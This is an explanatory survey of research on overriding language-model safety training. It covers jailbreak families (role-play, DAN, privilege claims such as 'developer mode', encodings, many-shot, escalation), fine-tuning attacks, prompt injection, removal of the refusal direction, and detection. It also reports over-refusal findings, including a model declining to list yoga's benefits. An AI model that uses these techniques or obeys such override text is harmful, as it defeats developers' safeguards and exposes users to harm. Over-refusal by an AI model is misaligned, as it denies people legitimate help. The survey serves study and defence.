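# Detecting and classifying methods that override safety training in language models

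## What does it mean to override a model's safety training?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that are adjusted during training. Most developers who release a model to the public also give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse or limit help with requests the developer judges harmful, such as a request for instructions for making a weapon. Overriding safety training means getting the model to give that help anyway, either by wording a prompt in a particular way or by changing the weights.

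### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model. It has broad abilities but no built-in safety rules, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

Developers teach a model to refuse in later stages of training. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, they continue the training on example requests paired with the replies they want, and some of those examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Training on preferences usually follows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the version used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. People compare replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict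 which reply they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, as *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, explains. Some developers also train on written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, an AI system generates the training feedback from stated principles.

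Safety examples can be a small fraction of a model's fine-tuning data. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of openly released models and their training recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows that recipe, reports that it uses 2.1 million examples for instruction tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. A safety dataset called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs, while a single collection of chat conversations supplies more than 302,000 of the examples.

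Because the Olmo developers also released the intermediate versions, outsiders can test when refusals appear during training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to each version of the 7-billion-parameter model and used another model to label the replies. On the SORRY-Bench requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, which fell to 3.0% after instruction tuning. The rate rose after DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On the AILuminate requests, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after instruction tuning and 9.8% after the final stage. Most of the drop therefore came with instruction tuning, and the later stages reversed a little of it. A reply counted as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so some of the base model's "safe" replies may simply have been useless.

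Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, added safety training to finished chat models and measured its cost as well as its benefit. They trained first on demonstrations, then on preference pairs. For each pair they sampled several answers from the model to a harmful prompt, marked a natural refusal as the preferred answer and marked an unsafe one as rejected. They then tested the models on harmful requests inside jailbreak text. Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, answered 31.8% of these before the extra training, 0.9% after the demonstrations and 0.2% after the preference pairs. (This share is the attack success rate, whose measurement raises problems of its own.)

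Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, followed a different pattern, rising after training on demonstrations and then falling after training on preference pairs. When the researchers put harmless requests inside the same kind of text, Apertus-8B refused 5.3% at the start, 20.5% after the demonstrations and 8.5% after the preference pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the figures were 10.0%, 35.9% and 21.3%, so preference training did not always reverse the increase. Much of the rise after the demonstrations consisted of partial or hedged answers, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers counted only full refusals. They had also added short harmless task requests to the training data. Without these, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse requests just because they were short.

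The training method also affects how a model computes a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour open to small corrections.

### Safety training and the safeguards around it

Safety training is in the weights, so every copy of the model carries it. "Safeguards" is a wider term for everything that limits misuse of a deployed model. A provider may also run separate classifiers that screen prompts and replies, restrict who can use which version, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers layer these measures because they do not trust any one of them alone. The Forum also lists attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as filtering the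 pretraining data. This protection does not depend on refusals that an attacker could override, though the attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or through further training.

An attack can defeat one safeguard but not another. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful reply from an open model running on a researcher's own computer, where safety training is the only safeguard. The prompt has overridden that training. In a hosted product, the model may write the same reply to the same prompt, but a classifier may block it before the user sees it. Conversely, a request written in cipher can get past a classifier that screens prompts, but the model can decode it and refuse. The safeguards as a whole have failed only when the harmful reply reaches the user. An attack's success rate against a model alone is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against a product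 built on that model.

For open models, testing without a safety instruction is often more realistic. Latif and colleagues trained their model with a safety instruction but removed it for testing, reasoning that users of an open model can't be relied on to supply one.

### Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Published definitions differ on which safeguards the prompt has to get past. NIST counts any direct prompting by the user intended to circumvent restrictions on the model's outputs. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, bases its definition on the filters, policies and system messages that constrain a model while it runs. A broad definition is more practical because a user who receives a harmful reply often cannot tell which safeguard failed.

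Many jailbreaks put a harmful request inside other text, such as a role-play or an encoding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls the original request the seed prompt and the altered one the attack prompt. The benchmark also separates the hazard (the kind of harm at stake) from the attack (the mechanism), since the same role-play attack can carry a request about violent crime or about someone's private data. Testing only seed prompts measures a model's ordinary safety, so a jailbreak test also uses attack prompts to measure how far that safety falls.

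A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes or weakens a model's safety training. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, formally distinguish it from a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, the model's weights θ stay fixed, and the attacker searches for prompts that maximise a measure of success, such as a lower likelihood of refusal. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker takes ordinary training examples, each pairing a prompt x with a proper reply y, and replaces y with a harmful reply y′. Training on these altered examples changes θ, so that the model behaves unsafely but performs almost as well as before on harmless tasks.

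A jailbreak has to be present in each conversation where it is used, so it leaves a trace in the text. After a successful fine-tuning attack, the model complies with plainly worded harmful requests, so the conversation may contain no trick. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Editing the weights directly can have the same effect without a training run.

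### Prompt injection and authorised testing

In indirect prompt injection, the best-known form of prompt injection, a third party's text hijacks a model that is working for someone else. People often use "prompt injection" as a synonym for jailbreak, but here the victim is the person the model is working for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in his CV that tells the model to approve him. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one stream of tokens, with no firm boundary between them, so it may act on the hidden line even though the candidate never had access to the system. The attack doesn't require any harmful content, so a model that refuses every harmful request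 could still be hijacked this way.

Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from a jailbreak when the user gives the rogue instruction, for example by telling a company's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. This is called direct prompt injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates it from a jailbreak using a set O, which contains every objective the model may pursue. Revealing the instructions is in O and conflicts only with higher-ranking instructions. Turning a pathogen into a weapon is outside O no matter who asks, so a prompt that seeks it is a jailbreak. O is an ideal that safety training only approximates. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction and also uses the source of an attack to separate jailbreaks and direct injections, which come from an authenticated user, from indirect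 injections, which do not.

*SoK* (2026), which maps the range of prompt injections under the name PIAtlas, defines an injection by its mechanism and a jailbreak by its goal and target, so one attack can be both. Some attacks fit only one definition. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no operator instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override, while forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection.

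Authorised red-teaming uses the same techniques as an attack, but with the developer's permission. Developers invite specialists to break their safeguards, and some pay outsiders for working jailbreaks through bug bounties. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer may give vetted safety researchers a version of the model with reduced refusal training. A red-teamer's prompt can match an attacker's word for word, so a detector that reads only the text cannot tell them apart, and the provider needs to know whose account it came from. NIST cautions that such evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find, so a clean result is limited evidence that a model is secure.

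### What an attacker can reach

An attacker who can only send prompts can reword a request, spread it over several turns, or have another model write and refine attempts. Some services also let users adjust the randomness of the output or see token probabilities, which can make it easier to find a prompt that works. The attacker has no access to the weights, and the provider can log each prompt and reply, limit the number of queries, and close the account.

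A provider's fine-tuning service lets customers upload examples and receive a model trained on them. An attacker using the service can change the weights but cannot inspect or copy them. NIST puts this under "model control" together with openly available weights, but the two should be treated separately because the provider keeps control of a hosted model. It can screen the uploaded data, test the model before and after training, and keep running its classifiers on the new model's output. Screening can miss an attack, however. Wang and Luan describe work in which no single uploaded example looked suspicious, but training on the full dataset still made the model less safe.

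An attacker who has a model's weights can run it without the provider. The attacker can train it on any data, edit the weights directly and alter its internal computation as it runs, and no outside classifier or account monitoring applies unless the attacker installs it. Full access also helps with jailbreaks, because an attacker can use an open model's calculations to search for strings of text that suppress refusals. NIST notes that some of these strings also work on closed models.

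### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors give each input a score that rises with the estimated likelihood that the input is an attack. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 20 are attacks and 980 are harmless. A detector scores each conversation from 0 to 1.

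| Threshold | Attacks flagged | True-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 49 of 980 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 147 of 980 | 15% |

Lowering the threshold catches three more attacks but also flags 98 more harmless conversations. Even at the stricter setting, 49 of the 64 flags are mistakes, because harmless conversations are so much more common than attacks. A true-positive rate is therefore of little use without the matching false-positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%.

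A detector can base its score on the prompt, the reply, the whole conversation or a set of uploaded training examples. It can also use the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and outputs one score, can sometimes detect a problem that the text alone does not show.

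## Why can safety training be overridden?

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and many later classifications of jailbreaks build on them. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model towards several goals, and a prompt can set those goals against each other. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining, so a model can often carry out a request in a form that nobody taught it to refuse. Later researchers studying open models found that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply and on a small part of the model's internal activity.

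### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt that exploits competing objectives makes refusal conflict with the other two goals. For example, a user can tell the model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, an answer is the most plausible continuation, because people rarely agree to something and refuse it in the next sentence. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT's objective rewarded preferred replies but also penalised the model for moving too far from its earlier predictions, which built in some trade-off between safety and the results of pretraining.

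Even without a conflict between training objectives, safety training can fail because it doesn't cover every kind of input the model understands, a problem called mismatched generalisation. The standard example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Large models learn the encoding during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably includes few or no encoded requests, so a model may never have learned to refuse them. Translating a request into another language or asking for an unusual output format can expose the same gap.

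Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI and Anthropic announced in March and April 2023. They applied each method to 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming and labelled the replies by hand. A reply counted as a success for the attacker if it addressed the harmful request, even if it was inaccurate. For some methods, they also tested a control, a near-copy of the prompt without the feature that was supposed to make it work.

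| What the prompt did | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 3% | 0% |
| Asked for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: asked for a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Banned the usual wording of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Control: reversed those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded both the request and the reply | 34% | 38% |
| Combined several methods (best result) | 94% | 84% |

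The controls support the explanation, at least for GPT-4. An agreeable opening worked on seven of 32 requests (22%), compared with two (6%) for a neutral greeting, and reversing the rules about wording removed their effect. These numbers are small. The results for combined methods are more reliable, because the researchers repeated the tests on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the prompts. The best combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude v1.3.

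Training a model against one kind of attack left it open to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other method worked. An attacker who tried every method would also have succeeded on all 32 requests with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

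New abilities can also create new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it could not reliably decode them. GPT-4 could, so it was easier to attack this way. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem, because competing objectives come from what developers train for, and safety training has to cover each new ability. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot screen it.

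The success rates describe models from early 2023 and don't indicate how current ones would fare, but researchers still use the two causes. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, applies them to models that accept images as well as text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), a paper on detection, sorts attacks by them. But Wei and colleagues could not check either cause directly because the companies had not published the models' weights or training data. They called their evidence indirect and asked for open replications.

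### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the base and chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The chat models refused in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

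The researchers then started the base models' replies with phrases like these. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a set opening, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect just by making such openings more likely.

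To see how safety training changes a model's predictions, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Partway through a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were similar to those of a model with no safety training.

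A short formula shows why this is a weakness. The probability π that a model gives a harmful reply h to a prompt x is the product of two factors:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(rest of h | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the reply. In the extreme case, safety training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never produces the harmful reply in ordinary use, but it is certain to complete it if something other than the model supplies the first token.

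Qi and colleagues also suggest how training produces this result. People who write example refusals do not write ones that begin partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost nothing to penalise.

Shallow safety training helps explain several seemingly unrelated attacks. Some interfaces let a user write the beginning of the model's reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when its reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it began with 40. Adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker finds by automated search, usually work by making an agreeable opening more likely. Changing how the model samples its words can also bypass the usual refusal. Fine-tuning attacks have their largest effect on the first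 few tokens of the reply.

If shallowness causes these weaknesses, deeper safety training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless requests and 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
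| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general ability fell only slightly, with its win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. Shallow safety training was therefore a cause of all these weaknesses. However, the suffix attack still succeeded half as often as before, so either the deeper training was incomplete or suffixes also work in another way.

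Safety training can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although they show up well only at special tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model partway through a harmful answer therefore seems to have the information it needs to stop, but shallow safety training leaves that information unused.

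### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The activations at any one point in a model are a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a position in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers.

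For each model, they averaged the activations over a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They repeated this at many points in the model and kept the r that had the most effect on refusal. When they then removed the component along r from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

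Editing a model's weights can make the removal of the refusal direction permanent. Arditi and colleagues tested models edited this way on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B answered 7.0% of them when asked directly before the edit and 79.2% after it. The edited Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% with no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. So a system prompt could restore much of Llama-2's refusal even without the refusal direction. The edit barely changed most other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% and the original 79.9%.

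The refusal direction may also explain how adversarial suffixes work. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests produced strong activity along the direction, and adding a random suffix made little difference. An adversarial suffix reduced the activity to about the level of a harmless request. The components that contribute most to the direction normally draw on the harmful instruction, but they drew on the adversarial suffix instead when it was present. This analysis covered one suffix on one model. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction may represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger.

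*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent a request's harmfulness in the activations at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal in the activations at the formatting tokens that follow. Leaving out these tokens reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes in its review of this work that a jailbreak can therefore suppress refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful.

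A model can also have more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of directions, in which any positive mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. Directions at right angles can still affect each other as the model computes, so the researchers also looked for pairs in which changing one leaves the other unaffected. They found some, which suggests that these models have several separate mechanisms for refusing.

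Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, help explain why one direction worked so well. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). But adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This suggests that a single direction can control safety refusals in these models even though it isn't the whole mechanism.

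The single-direction account fits reasoning models less well. These models write out a chain of thought before answering, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that their refusals depend on this written reasoning as well as the activations. Changing the activations had less effect if the original reasoning stayed in place. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the usual direction from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, reversed only 4% of refusals. Another direction removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

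Refusal is redundant in the weights as well. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two ways of selecting the 1% of a model's components that matter most for refusal. In four models, the two selections overlapped by 3% to 6%, yet either was enough to produce refusals.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) suggests that attackers get past refusal easily despite this redundancy because refusal, though spread over many directions in the activations, is fragile at the start of the reply. Even many internal mechanisms supporting refusal have little effect if they act mainly on the opening words and an attacker controls those words.

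### From causes to classes

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the causes given in *Jailbroken* and adds a third, lack of robustness. The 2025 preprint divides the text a model learns from into domains. The largest contains all the pretraining text. Within it are two partly overlapping groups, the replies that people marked as helpful and those they marked as harmful during preference training. Each class of attack exploits a different part of this domain structure.

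| Class | Weak point in the training | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Replies that are both helpful and harmful | Role-play, persuasion |
| Mismatched generalisation | Text that pretraining covered but safety training did not | Rare languages, ciphers |
| Lack of robustness | Harmful text with too few safety examples | Adversarial suffixes, repeated paraphrasing |
| Mixed | Two or more of the above | A rare language combined with paraphrasing |

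The taxonomy further divides mismatched generalisation into attacks on the input and attacks on the output, which require different defences. A provider can screen an encoded request before the model processes it. Screening the prompt does little against a user who writes the start of the model's reply, so the provider has to withhold that feature or check the output, neither of which is possible with an open model.

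Many attacks do not fit a single class. Peláez-González and colleagues list ten text-only methods or groups of methods as mixed, including those from *Jailbroken*, and two of the ten combine all three weaknesses. The line between mismatched generalisation and lack of robustness is also a matter of degree. It depends on whether safety training included no examples of a kind of text or too few, which people cannot tell without seeing the training data.

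### Can an outsider identify the cause?

Researchers usually infer why a jailbreak works from its prompt, and they sometimes agree. For example, Peláez-González and colleagues attribute the success of harmful requests presented as educational to competing objectives, as does *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026).

Researchers disagree about why agreeable openings work. Wei and colleagues attribute their success to competing objectives and Qi and colleagues to shallow safety training, while Peláez-González and colleagues' taxonomy classifies them under mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues asked the model to write the opening, whereas in the taxonomy's example the attacker inserts it directly. Both attacks work because the model continues from the opening, as all three explanations predict. Researchers also disagree about adversarial suffixes. The taxonomy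 classifies them under lack of robustness, but *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) classifies prompts found by automated search under competing objectives.

Controlled experiments can narrow down why a model failed to refuse. If it follows harmless requests in some encoding, and answers harmful ones that it would refuse in plain text, mismatched generalisation is a plausible cause. If it cannot follow the harmless ones, it may have failed to refuse only because it could not read the request. Even this test can be ambiguous, because an encoding may work in more than one way. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 answered 9% of harmful requests when only the request was encoded, 6% when only the reply was, and 34% when both were. Wei and colleagues infer from the effect of encoding the reply that the text a model has already written influences whether it refuses. Agreeable openings,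 their main example of competing objectives, exploit the same influence, and so share a mechanism with encoding, their main example of mismatched generalisation.

Studies of activations have not settled the question either. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes on nine types of attack to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, then tested them on a tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, which suggests that different attacks exploit different features. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) instead found evidence of overlap between attacks. Their activation patterns had cosine similarities of mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and subtracting the pattern of one type could also make a model refuse others, most consistently in Qwen 14B. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, across 20 open models, a prompt that worked on one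 model was more likely to work on another with similar internal representations. Jailbreaks probably share part of their mechanism and differ in the rest, but these studies do not show that the differences match the proposed causes.

Researchers could test this more directly on an open model with published safety data, such as Olmo 3. They could check whether the data contain a given kind of prompt, add examples if they do not, and see whether the attack still works. If it stopped working, the missing examples would be a likely reason it had worked before.

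For everyday use, a classification can rely on features of the text instead. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026), for example, used such a classification to label 1,364 Italian dialogues in which the harmful intent emerges gradually. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by contrast, classifies attacks by mechanism and lists 17 mechanisms in 8 categories. Because an attack can use several mechanisms at once, the benchmark classifies each attack by its dominant one.

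## What kinds of prompts override safety training, and how are they classified?

Most jailbreaks that people write by hand draw on a fairly small set of techniques, often several at once. Giarrusso and colleagues sorted 31 techniques, a few of which have further variants, into seven families. They refined earlier classifications using attacks from a red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome, where 48 master's students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. In some of the exercise's nine tasks, the students tried to get dangerous information, biased text or private data out of the model. In others, they tried to get around instructions in the system prompt, such as an order to keep a certain word secret.

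### Fiction, false authority and persuasion

In the largest family, impersonation and fiction, the attacker usually leaves the harmful request readable but changes its setting. The model plays a character, the request becomes part of a story or a joke, or the user presents it as research. These prompts exploit competing objectives, because playing a part or helping with research is normally harmless. A detector could check whether the requested text would still help someone cause harm without the story around it. The type of character is another clue, because novelists probably need a chatbot without rules less often than they need a villain. In dialogues that combined several techniques, the students used role-play 331 times, and the model played a fictional AI in 240 of those cases.

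In a privilege claim, the user tells the model that its normal limits don't apply. The user may claim to be an administrator, announce a "developer mode" or state that the model has already been jailbroken. Giarrusso and colleagues also include capital letters and other formatting that imitates an urgent command. *SoK*, the review of 272 studies, attributes such failures to overreliance on user instructions, meaning that the model follows commands without a reliable way to tell trusted ones from untrusted ones. The provider can distinguish them more easily because genuine operator instructions normally arrive through the system prompt. A claim of special status in a user's message is therefore suspicious, and the provider can check it against the account's permissions.

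Persuasive prompts pressure the model or give it a reason to comply. The attacker may offer an apparently logical argument, cite experts, praise the model, invent a deadline or make threats. Some attackers repeat the request or claim that the model has answered it before. Giarrusso and colleagues say these prompts work because models learn patterns of negotiation and social influence from the human dialogue in their training data, and an attacker can use these patterns against the safety training. A detector could look for pressure that adds nothing to the task and for repeats of a request that the model has already refused. It would also flag some harmless users, because they plead, flatter and mention deadlines too, and it couldn't confirm from the text alone that a user who claims to be a doctor is one.

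### Overload and disguise

Giarrusso and colleagues use the term "cognitive overload" for prompts that draw the model's attention away from the harmful part. The attacker may hide the request among distracting instructions or in a very long text, rewrite it as a math problem, split it into fragments for the model to recombine, or ask for code that would accomplish the harmful goal.

The family probably covers more than one weakness. A very long prompt contains the harmful passage as a small share of the text, while a fragmented request may contain no harmful passage until the model puts the pieces together. A detector could scan a long prompt in sections, but this would not catch a fragmented request. To catch those, it could look for instructions to combine or solve something. The provider could also screen the reply, where the harmful content has to appear in usable form.

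Encoding and obfuscation change the form of the request. This family includes misspellings, words split by punctuation, paraphrases, rare languages and codes such as Base64. It also includes short trigger phrases that make a model more likely to comply, and instructions hidden in code comments, data files or images. Many of these methods exploit mismatched generalisation. Some leave visible traces, such as mixed alphabets or long strings with no ordinary words. Programmers also paste in such strings for legitimate reasons, so a detector works better if it converts the text back into plain language and screens the result. Paraphrases leave no such traces because they are already ordinary text.

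A disguise can also make a request too hard for the model to follow, as Base64 did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *SoK* reports tests of the same attacks on five open models and six hosted models, which the researchers could reach only through a provider's interface. In 20.3% of the tests on open models, the model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the version rewritten by the attack. This happened in 4.2% of the tests on hosted models. Not all the attacks were encodings, but the researchers found that some of the rewritten requests were hard for the models to understand. Minerva-7B may have had the same difficulty, since encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families.

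### Conflicting goals and poisoned context

Prompts in the conflicting-goals family often dictate the model's opening words, forbid refusals, tell the model to disregard earlier instructions or urge it to use its own judgement. Other prompts in the family pair a harmful task with a legitimate one, or hide the harm in a routine task such as summarising or completing a text. Giarrusso and colleagues link the whole family to competing objectives. Many of these prompts should be fairly easy to detect, because the attacker has to state the conflicting instruction and few ordinary users forbid a model to refuse. Harm hidden in a routine task is harder to detect, because the instruction is innocent and only the supplied text is harmful.

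Giarrusso and colleagues call the last family "data poisoning", a term that usually means tampering with training data. In their usage, the attacker fills the conversation with material that makes a harmful answer look like the natural next step. The attacker may start with innocent questions and escalate over several turns, or plant false facts or biased premises and build on them later. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker supplies a long series of examples in which a model answers harmful requests.

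These attacks exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is processing and continue it. A many-shot prompt is relatively easy to recognise by its long run of invented questions and answers. Escalation is harder to recognise because a detector that scores each message separately may flag nothing until the last one. A detector would need to score the whole conversation and track how the requests change.

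### How often each family worked

Of the 1,364 dialogues, 185 were successful attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled each dialogue by hand with every technique it contained. They added two categories outside the seven families, one for plain requests and one for trigger strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search.

| Technique | Dialogues | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
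| Poisoned context | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege claims | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Trigger strings from automated search | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The table does not reliably show which family is most dangerous. Most dialogues had several labels, so one successful attack can count towards several families, and the seven family totals add up to 2,296. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Attempts to break an arbitrary rule in the system prompt succeeded 48% of the time, so a family that students used mainly for that task would look more effective than it was. Every family succeeded more often than plain requests, but for the least successful families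 the difference could be due to chance. All the results come from one small model.

The figures for particular techniques are more informative, though the samples are smaller. Gradual escalation used alone succeeded in 12 of 36 dialogues. Students who dictated the start of the reply or inserted a made-up opening to the conversation succeeded 31.1% of the time. DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which combine fiction with conflicting goals, succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues. Presenting a request as research or as part of another harmless activity was the most versatile technique, succeeding at least once on each of the nine tasks.

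### Distinctions that cut across the families

The seven families describe what a prompt does, but not how the attacker arrived at it. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 17 attacks by how they are made, separating prompts that people write from prompts that a program finds by search. Some search programs keep the most successful prompts from each round and vary them. Others use a second language model to write and revise attempts. An attacker who has a copy of the model's weights can also use the model's own calculations in the search.

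A prompt found by search can belong to any of the families. If a language model wrote it, it may read like a role-play written by a person. If a program searched token by token, the prompt may look like nonsense, which is easier to flag. In both cases, a provider should be able to see the search, because it sends many similar prompts, most of which fail.

Categories can overlap when a classification mixes the two kinds of distinction. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, divided attacks into template-based, encoding-based and optimisation-based in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. The first two groups describe the finished prompt and the third describes how someone found it, so a template improved by automated search is both template-based and optimisation-based.

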